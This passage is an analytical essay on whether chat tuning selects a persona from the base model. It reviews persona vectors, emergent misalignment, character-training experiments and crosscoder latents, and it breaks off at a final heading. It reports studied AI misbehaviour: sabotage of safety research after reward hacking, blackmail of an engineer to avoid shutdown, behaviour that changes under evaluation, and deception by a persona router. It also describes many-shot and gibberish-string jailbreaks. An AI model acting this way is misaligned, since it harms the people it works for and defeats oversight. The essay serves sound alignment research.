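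GPT-OSS refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector for evil, which left one side of the subtraction empty. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector in a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. Extraction can therefore fail because a model refuses to supply examples, even when adding the vector would change its behavior.

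## The view that chat tuning selects a persona

Work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis suggests that a suitable character already existed in the model before chat tuning. According to the selection view, tuning mainly selects the character that answers the user and then refines it.

The idea took shape in 2022, when Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained on many people's writing has to infer what the current author believes and wants. People contradict each other, so a network that averaged their beliefs would predict everyone's writing badly. In *Simulators*, published the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared the network to the laws of physics and its characters to things that happen under those laws.

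Shanahan and colleagues applied this to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the example of a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have picked anything. If the experimenter regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that developers had specified little about the Assistant's inner life. The network has to fill the gap from its training text, which includes science fiction about AI.

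Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the view. In February 2026 they gave it a name, the persona selection model, and gathered the evidence for it. Their version comes down to four premises:

1. A base model can simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Each tuning example is evidence about which persona the Assistant is.
3. The chat model produces the Assistant with the same machinery it uses for other personas.
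4. The Assistant's traits therefore explain most of the chat model's behaviour.

On this view, tuning can still teach the network new skills. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it. Tuning also leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts that open with many invented exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. In their explanation, the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

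### Many personas in the base model

A base model can write in many voices, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the model's expectations about AI characters come from what it has read about AI. The researchers added documents about AI behaviour to the pre-training text and measured how often the resulting base models chose a misaligned action. Extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51%, while extra text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The improvement carried over to a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The text about misaligned AI may have had less effect because ordinary text already contains many descriptions of menacing AI.

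*Whether, Not Which* (2026) presents another result as direct support for the selection view. Classifiers could detect emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of tuned ones. This is good evidence that emotional representations a persona could use exist before tuning. But a base model could represent the sadness in a passage without simulating a character who has lasting goals and a consistent personality.

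The premise also depends on what counts as a persona. One commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggested that even an automated weather station has one, because it produces text in a recognisable way. If the word covers every source of text, the premise is almost trivially true and gives no reason to expect human-like behaviour from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues list a precise definition as an open problem.

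### Tuning examples as evidence

The second premise treats tuning as a form of Bayesian updating. If $D$ is a set of tuning examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a reply $y_i$, the probability that the Assistant is character $c$ becomes

$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the character's probability before tuning. Characters who would probably have written the replies gain probability, and the others lose it.

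This view offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The table uses invented numbers for three possible Assistants to show how this could happen.

| Character | Before tuning | Chance of writing the insecure code | After one example | After two examples |
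|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

Suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, and all three characters would comply 80% of the time. The equal factors cancel, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. When researchers add such a request to the training prompts, a method they call inoculation prompting, the model indeed doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though it has learned from the same code.

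Anthropic found the same pattern with a different kind of bad behaviour. According to its summary of *the persona selection model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When Claude was asked to cheat during training, it did not go on to express that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

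Training can also shift a model's apparent identity without any examples of bad behaviour. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on innocuous preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model began to identify as Hitler.

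If tuning examples are evidence about a character, plain statements about the character should shape the model's behavior too. Learning by imitation alone would not predict this effect, but two experiments found it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no demonstrations of this. Hua and colleagues later trained a Llama model on documents stating that the model adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

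A critic in the comments on Marks and colleagues' post objected that the view could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code because they don't know better, and very few are malicious. If training on insecure code had left the model harmless, a supporter could have cited these base rates and counted that as a success too. The critic asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

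One author replied that the insecure code doesn't look like ordinary mistakes. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. In another example, the user wants help with a health app, and the reply passes patients' insurance data to a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The author also argued that the trained model should be compared with the model before training. Misaligned replies remain fairly rare after training on insecure code, but they are more common than before. Similarly, in the invented numbers, the careless programmer is the most likely after one example, but the malicious one is 23 times as likely as before. The critic accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

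The reply answers the point about base rates, but the view remains very flexible. The table could include a fourth character who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, with a prior probability of 0.1% and a 90% chance of writing the code. The malicious programmer starts out ten times as likely, but each example multiplies the odds in favour of the fourth character by $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$. After 20 examples the fourth character is more likely, and after thousands it is almost certain. Strict Bayesian updating would then produce a model that misbehaves only when it writes code. Whether training generalises broadly or narrowly therefore depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

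Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as strict conditioning. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may favour a broad change of character over a narrow exception because the broad change is easier to reach. This is a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, but it depends on how networks learn rather than on the premise about evidence.

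### The same machinery after tuning

Evidence inside the network can show whether a change in behaviour involves a character that existed before tuning. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and found several SAE latents that had become more active. Steering with one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, increased or reduced the misaligned behaviour more than steering with any other. This latent is also active on pre-training documents that quote morally questionable characters.

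This is some of the best evidence for the third premise because it connects the fine-tuning, the misbehaviour and older text about people. The label still goes a little beyond the evidence. A latent that is active on villains' speeches might represent a type of person, or hostile language regardless of who is speaking. Either would be a case of reuse, but only the first would show that the network reuses a persona.

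Marks and colleagues also cite latents from several Claude models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for inner conflict is active when the model faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about characters who face one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent for panic is active on descriptions of panicking people and when someone threatens to shut the model down. In Claude Opus 4.5, a latent for holding back one's thoughts is active when the model fails to reveal information it has and on stories about people concealing their feelings. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are further evidence of reuse.

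There are also general reasons to expect chat tuning to select a persona. A base model has already learned to simulate people pursuing goals in all sorts of situations. Almost all chat-tuning data is dialogue that a knowledgeable, helpful person could have written, so adapting an existing character fits the data with little change to the network. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of growing new limbs.

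Experiments on how much fine-tuning can teach have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly draws out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to gain the ability from scratch. Neither experiment was about character, but the chess result makes it harder to assume that chat tuning only selects a persona the model already has.

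Marks and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about this evidence themselves. Latents from pre-training may be easier to interpret because ordinary text provides many examples for labeling them. Latents created by tuning could be more obscure, in which case researchers would mostly report the reused ones. The chat-specific latents in Gemma show that researchers can interpret some of what tuning adds.

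### How much the Assistant's traits explain

If the Assistant is a character built from human characters, it should sometimes make mistakes that only a human character would make. Models do make such mistakes, and developers are unlikely to have trained for them. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

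The invented blazer is better evidence that the network represents the speaker as human than the mention of ancestors is. Most articles about human evolution use "we" and "our", so a network could reproduce these common phrases without representing the speaker as human. The blazer is much harder to explain that way.

The Assistant can also resemble AI characters from fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, in which the assistant tries not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal. But the researchers had written the part about a secret goal, so the result shows that the model drew on these stories and essays to fill in a plausible one, not that the default Assistant has a secret goal.

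Some of the mistakes chat models make don't resemble the behaviour of any character. Chat models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes in its reasoning and no in its reply, then apologised and changed its answer back to yes. Researchers can also use optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, though reading these strings would not make an ordinary person more compliant.

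Marks and colleagues respond that an author's limits affect the characters. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C may write a brilliant chemist who says so, and readers learn nothing about the chemist from the mistake. Similarly, they suggest that the Assistant character is competent but the network portrays it badly because of its own limits. The gibberish strings would impair the network as alcohol impairs an author.

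This is reasonable for a task the network can't do, such as counting letters. It is less convincing for 3 + 5, because Haiku had just given the right answer. Their explanation is that the network portrays the Assistant as both knowledgeable and inclined to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions. With enough explanations of this kind, hardly any behaviour could count against the view. Researchers would need independent evidence that the network lacks an ability, such as it making the same mistake when it writes as a mathematics teacher.

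Other critics point to training incentives. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that much current misbehaviour probably comes from reinforcement learning that graded hard-to-check tasks badly. On this account, training rewarded habits that happened to score well, and these now act more like "subconscious" drives than goals the AI deliberately pursues. A supporter of the selection view could reply that people have such habits too. But a developer would need to examine the grading to predict them, and asking what kind of person the Assistant is might not help.

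The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select for human concepts such as helpfulness fairly easily, but doubts that this is a sound plan for superintelligent systems, because personas are an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues share some of these doubts. They are confident that the Assistant persona is an important part of current behaviour, but not that it explains that behaviour completely or will remain a good explanation as tuning becomes longer and more intensive. Their impression is that the persona view didn't become less useful in 2025, when the amount of tuning rose substantially.

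A reader raised another possibility from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant's character instead of replacing it with a different one. In the discussion that followed, one of Marks and colleagues suggested that something descended from the Assistant might survive but no longer resemble any persona in the pre-training text. The third premise could then remain roughly true even though the fourth had become useless for prediction.

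### What might lie behind the Assistant

The fourth premise would also fail if something other than the Assistant controlled what the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. A popular meme depicts this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own, though the Assistant it simulates does.

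The router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present, falls between these. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personas when boredom seems likely. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

A router could also deceive users without a dishonest persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to give knowledgeable answers but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a method for detecting lies in the persona might miss the deception.

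There may also be something more human-like behind the Assistant. An actor persona could be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not. Or the network could be generating a whole story about an assistant, and the assistant might turn bad as part of the plot even though the character has no such intention.

One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant doesn't write. In one version, the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks: calculating the probability that two dice add up to 7 (heads), or writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible (tails). The user's message stops at the words "it came up", and the network continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time.

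Marks and colleagues repeated this with five tasks that Claude prefers and five that it disfavours. They paired each preferred task with each disfavoured one and used every pair twice, swapping which task was assigned to heads. This gave 50 prompts and means that a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result. The chat model gave substantially more probability to the outcome it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, so the tendency comes from training after the base model.

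| What lies behind the Assistant | How it could explain the coin flips |
|---|---|
| An agent of its own | The network has acquired the same preferences as the Assistant and acts on them in the user's turn. |
| A router | The router brings in a persona with the Assistant's preferences even while the user is speaking. |
| A neutral simulator | The Assistant's traits leak into other text that the network writes. |
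| An author or a story | The network has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. |

Marks and colleagues offer explanations of the result based on the agent, the simulator and the story. An explanation based on the router is less natural, because a router chooses who speaks and the speaker here is already the user. The result is clearly a problem for the strictest version of the simulator view, in which tuning changes only how the Assistant is portrayed, but the simulator view can explain the result if it allows for leakage.

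The experiment may also measure an aversion to harmful text more than a preference about tasks. In a related test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, and it always changed the subject. A simulator with a content filter would do the same, and would also avoid a coin flip result that leads to a request for a poisoning program. Coin flips between two harmless tasks, one of which Claude strongly prefers, would help separate the two explanations.

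Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the hidden-agent view. Without chat formatting, chat models usually continue text much as base models do, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the request for a poem about cats. One might expect an agent with its own goals to pursue them there too. But an agent with a reason to hide could behave the same way, and Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle much.

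### How widely character training carries over

If tuning selects a character, a small amount of well-chosen data should change behaviour in situations that the data doesn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training for Claude 4, which was mostly ordinary chat, hadn't prepared the model for dramatic stories about an AI, so it fell back on what it had learned about such stories in pre-training. The model also misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

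The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured its average rate of misaligned behaviour in three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
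| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so the data looks unlike the test. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

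The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, little better than with no added training, so the subject of the advice wasn't enough by itself. This makes sense if examples are evidence about a character. Someone who refuses to blackmail a colleague might be decent or might fear being caught, and we can tell which only if we know their reasons.

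The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation prompting, putting an instruction to stop at nothing before replies in which the AI behaves well. This reduced misalignment further. The selection view would predict this result, since good behaviour under pressure to be ruthless is stronger evidence of good character than good behaviour without that pressure.

Training on documents also lowered the blackmail rate, as one would expect from the Pangolin experiment. The rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI, although the texts weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which was likely to preserve it.

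OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and chat tuning. Midtraining a model on the documents about misaligned AI from *Alignment Pretraining* made it less aligned on questions close to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a change in what a model expects of AI characters doesn't reliably last into the finished assistant.

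Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, so he is not a hostile critic. His assessment is general, whereas Kutasov and colleagues describe controlled experiments and highlight the methods that worked best. Both can be right, because the training Kutasov and colleagues did on dilemmas like the test is an example of a narrow change.

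The selection view can account for the narrow changes by assuming that the network learned about a character who behaves well only in certain situations, like the programmer who is decent except when writing code. This explanation is coherent, but it would be much more useful if developers could use it to predict which training data will have a broad effect. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that data should show the reasons for good behaviour, which is a start, but they can't yet fully explain why their methods work.

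They also found a sign that tuning may not fully select a character. After training on the constitution, the model had learned a good deal about Claude but did not always answer as Claude. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". The gap remained when they added high-quality dialogues in which the assistant followed the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5.

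## Whether chat-specific latents count against the selection view

Chat tuning seems to do more than select a persona that the base model could already simulate. Selection alone would require no new concepts, but some latents in Gemma's chat model, including those for personal questions and false statements, pass the tests for being absent from the base model's activations.

This argument counts against one version of the selection view, in which tuning changes only how probable each character is and the network otherwise keeps predicting pre-training text. Marks and colleagues accept this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They cite chat-specific latents as evidence that tuning teaches the network something new, and add that these are under 1% of the latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. They think the finding counts against only extreme versions of the view, since in their own version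 tuning refines the Assistant as well as selecting it. But they say they have no good way to judge how much tuning adds, and they leave open whether the additions extend the Assistant persona or are learned from scratch, and whether that distinction matters.

The 1% figure is not very reassuring, because a few latents can have a large effect. In the patching test by Minder and colleagues, about 2% of the dictionary's latents closed half of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a reply.

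A better reply is that selection alone could produce latents that look chat-specific. Latent Scaling searches the base model's activations only on the tokens where the latent is active. Suppose both models represent "the one being asked is an AI" with a strength proportional to the probability they give it. On "When were you scared?", a base model trained on novels and interviews might give it 10% and the chat model nearly 100%. The ratio would be about 0.1, low enough for the latent to pass as chat-specific, even though tuning had changed only a probability. A latent would count against strict selection if the base model didn't use the latent's direction on any text, but Latent Scaling can't establish that.

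### Three readings

There are three ways to read a latent that passes the tests:

- **New concept:** tuning created a direction for which the base model had no use.
- **Old concept, new use:** the base model had the concept, and tuning made the network activate it on different text or connected it to a different reply.
- **By-product of the method:** both models have the concept on the same text, but the crosscoder or the chat format hides it in the base model.

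Minder and colleagues list the crosscoder's inability to separate new concepts from old ones with new uses among the main limitations of their work.

Even a new concept need not count against the selection view, because on that view tuning can also teach the Assistant new skills. Minder and colleagues describe 15 chat-specific latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder in detail. Five concern refusal. Most of the others detect what the user wants (a summary, a rewrite, a reply of a certain length) or what is wrong with the message. None represents a character trait such as warmth or honesty. Similarly, a new help desk worker learns to recognise requests the desk can't handle without becoming a different person.

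The personal-question latent, 2138, is the one most closely related to the Assistant's character, because how the Assistant talks about itself is part of who it seems to be. A new direction that controlled one of the Assistant's traits, and that no pre-training text activated, would be much stronger evidence against the selection view than a new direction for recognising requests for summaries.

### What the ratios suggest

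The reconstruction ratio from Latent Scaling hints at which reading fits a latent, because a higher ratio suggests that the base model already had something similar on the same tokens. In the table, rank 1 has the lowest ratio among the 134 chat-only latents.

| Latent | Active on | Reconstruction ratio | Rank | Template tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2138 | personal questions | 0.43 | 131 | 27.5% |
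| 58070 | requests with information missing | 0.38 | 125 | 24.8% |
| 14350 | false information from the user | 0.33 | 115 | 16.0% |
| 20384 | prejudice and stereotypes | 0.25 | 82 | 32.3% |
| 6583 | questions about things the model has no access to | 0.25 | 79 | 38.7% |
| 62019 | false information from the user | 0.22 | 65 | 47.5% |
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 0.22 | 63 | 27.0% |
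| 24613 | harmful content | 0.18 | 40 | 54.3% |
| 7736 | sensitive content in general | 0.15 | 33 | 48.0% |
| 38009 | a refusal the model has already given | 0.06 | 7 | 96.6% |

(The paper's own summary swaps the labels of latents 20384 and 24613. The labels above follow its example prompts.)

Minder and colleagues published these figures to show that the latents are chat-specific, and did not use the ranks to estimate which concepts are older. Taken at face value, the ranks suggest that latent 2138 is largely an old concept, since only three chat-only latents have a higher ratio. Latent 14350 also looks like a fairly old concept. Both results are plausible, because base models already represent whether a text addresses someone and whether a statement is false.

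The inference fails, however, at the other end of the table. Latent 38009 reaches 44.8 after Gemma declines to say something offensive about Swiss people and 29.1 after a reply that refuses to say where Paris is, so it tracks refusal rather than harm. A base model must surely represent that a speaker has just refused, because this affects what the other speaker will say next. But latent 38009 is active almost entirely on template tokens, which the base model handles badly, so its very low ratio probably reflects the unfamiliar format more than a new concept.

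The same problem affects the rest of the ranking. Across the 15 latents, the rank correlation between the share of template tokens and the reconstruction ratio is about −0.74. For example, of the two latents for false information, 62019 is active on template tokens three times as often as 14350, and its ratio is a third lower.

Comparing latents with similar shares of template tokens partly controls for format. Latents 2138 (personal questions) and 70149 (harmful requests) both have about 27%, but their ratios are 0.43 and 0.22. Format is therefore unlikely to explain why the latent for personal questions seems more present in the base model, but overlapping directions could. If the direction of latent 2138 partly overlaps with one for questions in general, the base reconstruction will contain some of it whether or not the base model recognises personal questions.

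Even the ratio of 0.43 is lower than expected for a concept both models use in the same way. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents don't overlap with those of the shared latents that Minder and colleagues sampled for comparison. So tuning probably changed how the network handles personal questions, most likely by building on something the base model already had.

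### SAEs that work on both models

Marks and colleagues take the fact that SAEs trained on base models also work on chat models as evidence that tuning reuses concepts the base model already had. Researchers have tested how well these SAEs transfer by replacing a chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicts text. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model.

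The result has exceptions. The SAEs could not reconstruct activations of unusual size, such as those at the start of a text, and they did not transfer for the first generation of Gemma 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning, and that some latents may carry over even when the SAE as a whole works poorly.

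SAE transfer results are averages over many tokens, so a good result would be barely worse if tuning had added a few hundred latents that are each active on few of those tokens. A good result therefore rules out the idea that tuning rebuilt the network's concepts in general, which nobody in this debate proposes, but it doesn't show where latent 2138 came from.

### Refusal before chat tuning

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about refusal in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

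The researchers also computed a refusal direction in each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the direction to the base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing the direction almost stopped it refusing. A direction computed from either the base or chat version of a model also worked in the other, so tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

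The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests. These refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced claims that the model didn't understand the request or couldn't answer it. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues conclude that tuning may have changed the mechanism more in this model, though they note that it is less capable than the others.

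LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three whose pre-training text predates ChatGPT, so the other two may have learned to refuse partly from chatbot transcripts. Commenters on the post added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data and that Qwen2's data includes text written by earlier Qwen models. A base model trained on chatbot text has already had some indirect chat tuning, so finding a concept in that model doesn't show that human writing was enough to teach the concept.

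A follow-up in the comments tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection assembled before ChatGPT. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of the harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The description doesn't mention refusing, so specifying the character was enough to bring out the behaviour, which fits the selection view well. However, some of the refusals were again claims of incapacity, and the model often wrote nonsense without the description.

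The experiment is less informative about Gemma's chat-specific refusal latents. It shows that base models can refuse and that a broad refusal direction can exist before tuning, but latent 20384 distinguishes prejudice from other grounds for refusal. Its value is 0 on a question about building a bomb and 47.9 on a message about disliking French people. Tuning could have divided an existing general response into more specific ones.

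### Concepts that appear in new places

The L1 crosscoder's 109 pairs of twin latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, are evidence of old concepts with new uses. To test whether the latents in a pair activate together, Minder and colleagues counted an activation as strong if it exceeded 70% of the highest value that either latent reached. They then calculated how often one latent was strong while the other was below 30% of that value. The score is 0 if strong activations always coincide and 1 if they never do.

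Some of the 60% of pairs that are active mainly in different contexts have scores close to 1. Both models process the same text, so a score near 1 means each model uses the concept where the other doesn't. Minder and colleagues also conclude that the models can encode a concept in the same way but use it differently. But the pairs include only a small share of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents and none of the latents in the table above, which come from the BatchTopK crosscoder.

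A small experiment on colours shows how easily this kind of change can produce exclusive latents. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B were fine-tuned on 2,000 texts that stopped just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned to give the right colour every time, and the other learned to give the wrong colour half the time. The fine-tuning changed only the relation between two existing concepts, but a crosscoder still found an exclusive latent in each copy that promoted both words. The two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

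The tied crosscoder is an attempt to represent such cases properly. Instead of a single strength per latent, it gives each concept three, one for tokens where both models have it and one for each model alone. Leaving out the constants, it rebuilds the activations as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j\left(f_j^{\text{shared}}+f_j^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j\left(f_j^{\text{shared}}+f_j^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

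For example, a concept might be active on 100 tokens in the chat model and 60 in the base model, with 40 in common. The shared strength then covers those 40 tokens, the chat strength covers the 60 where the concept is active only in the chat model, and the base strength covers the 20 where it is active only in the base model. All three strengths belong to the same concept, so a researcher can look at the 20 base-only tokens to see what the concept meant before tuning.

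This works for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In one group of latents, the chat strength is active when the assistant refuses a request, and the base strength is active on refusals in ordinary questions and answers. In another group, the chat strength is also active on refusals, but the base strength is active on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat tuning seems to have combined several things people write when they decline responsibility or refuse to help.

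No group in the tied crosscoder was clearly new to the chat model. In every group with an active chat strength, the shared strength was active on more tokens. But the training setting rewarded the crosscoder for combining different concepts into one group, so it may have attached new concepts to old ones. With a weaker setting, some new concepts might have had their own groups.

### Evidence for something new

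If the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were old directions active in new places, some should closely match a latent that the base model uses. Minder and colleagues searched for matches among the latents with a relative norm difference below 0.6, which include all the shared ones. They found no match with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

That is evidence against the simplest kind of reuse, but the threshold is strict. In the same crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents have a similarity above 0.9 between their own directions in the two models, so the other 39% would fail the test even when compared with themselves. Searching at 0.7 or 0.8, or searching for combinations of several old latents, like the refusals and disclaimers, could find older latents related to the chat-only ones.

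The chat format is also unlikely to account for every chat-specific latent. Minder and colleagues replaced several of the template tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and hash marks, for their Llama crosscoders. They still found 97 chat-only latents with the BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 of which were false. Using ordinary tokens removes the most obvious source of by-products, though it doesn't make the whole dialogue familiar to a base model.

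Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may also be missing new concepts because they can't interpret them. There is no sign of this in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where automatic explanations worked about equally well for latents with low and high error and reconstruction ratios. But the crosscoder's reconstruction error contains a good deal of the difference between the models, and it would include any new structure that doesn't fit a dictionary of sparse directions.

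### Tests that would separate the readings

The table gives the results one would expect under each reading.

| Test | New concept | Old concept, new use | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the direction in the base model on many kinds of text | little or nothing | present on some other text | present on the same text in a format the base model can read |
| Add the direction to the base model's activations | little related effect | an effect that fits the label | an effect that fits the label |
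| Train a new crosscoder with a different method | latent returns | latent returns, often close to an older one | latent disappears or becomes shared |
| Follow the latent through tuning | direction appears during tuning | direction is there from the start and its use changes | no consistent pattern |

The first test would be easy to run on latent 2138. A researcher could write "When were you scared?" as a plain-text dialogue, with "User:" and "Assistant:" as labels, measure how far the base model's activations extend along the latent's direction, and compare the result with that for "When are people scared?" The researcher could take other questions put to a particular person from interviews and novels. The chat model should read the same plain text as a control, because if the latent is inactive there too, its absence from the base model means little.

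*Base LLMs refuse too* comes close to this test, but only for refusal. It also shows how much the format matters. With Gemma's official template, the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, but it could answer once Kissane and colleagues changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons. Minder and colleagues report no comparable test for personal questions or false statements.

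A stricter version would first teach the base model to read the template. Developers could continue its pre-training on ordinary forum conversations with template tokens around each message, using no text by or about assistants. They could then train a new crosscoder on this model and the chat model. Any latent that stopped being chat-only would probably have been a by-product of the format. If latent 38009 remained chat-only, it would be a much better candidate for a new concept than it is now.

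A related result for the second test comes from work on reasoning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned two Qwen base models on mathematics. They looked at questions from other subjects that only the model tuned by reinforcement learning answered correctly, and identified latents that were more active in that model. Amplifying 50 of these latents in the base version of Qwen3 4B corrected between 21% and 38% of its wrong answers, depending on the subject. The researchers conclude that the base model had the knowledge but did not normally activate it.

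That would be a clear case of an old ability with a new use, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the base model had answered all of these questions wrongly, so any change to its answers could only improve its score. Even random changes would correct some answers to multiple-choice questions. A researcher who adds latent 2138's direction to a base model should therefore also check that random directions of the same length don't have the same effect.

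### Following latents through tuning

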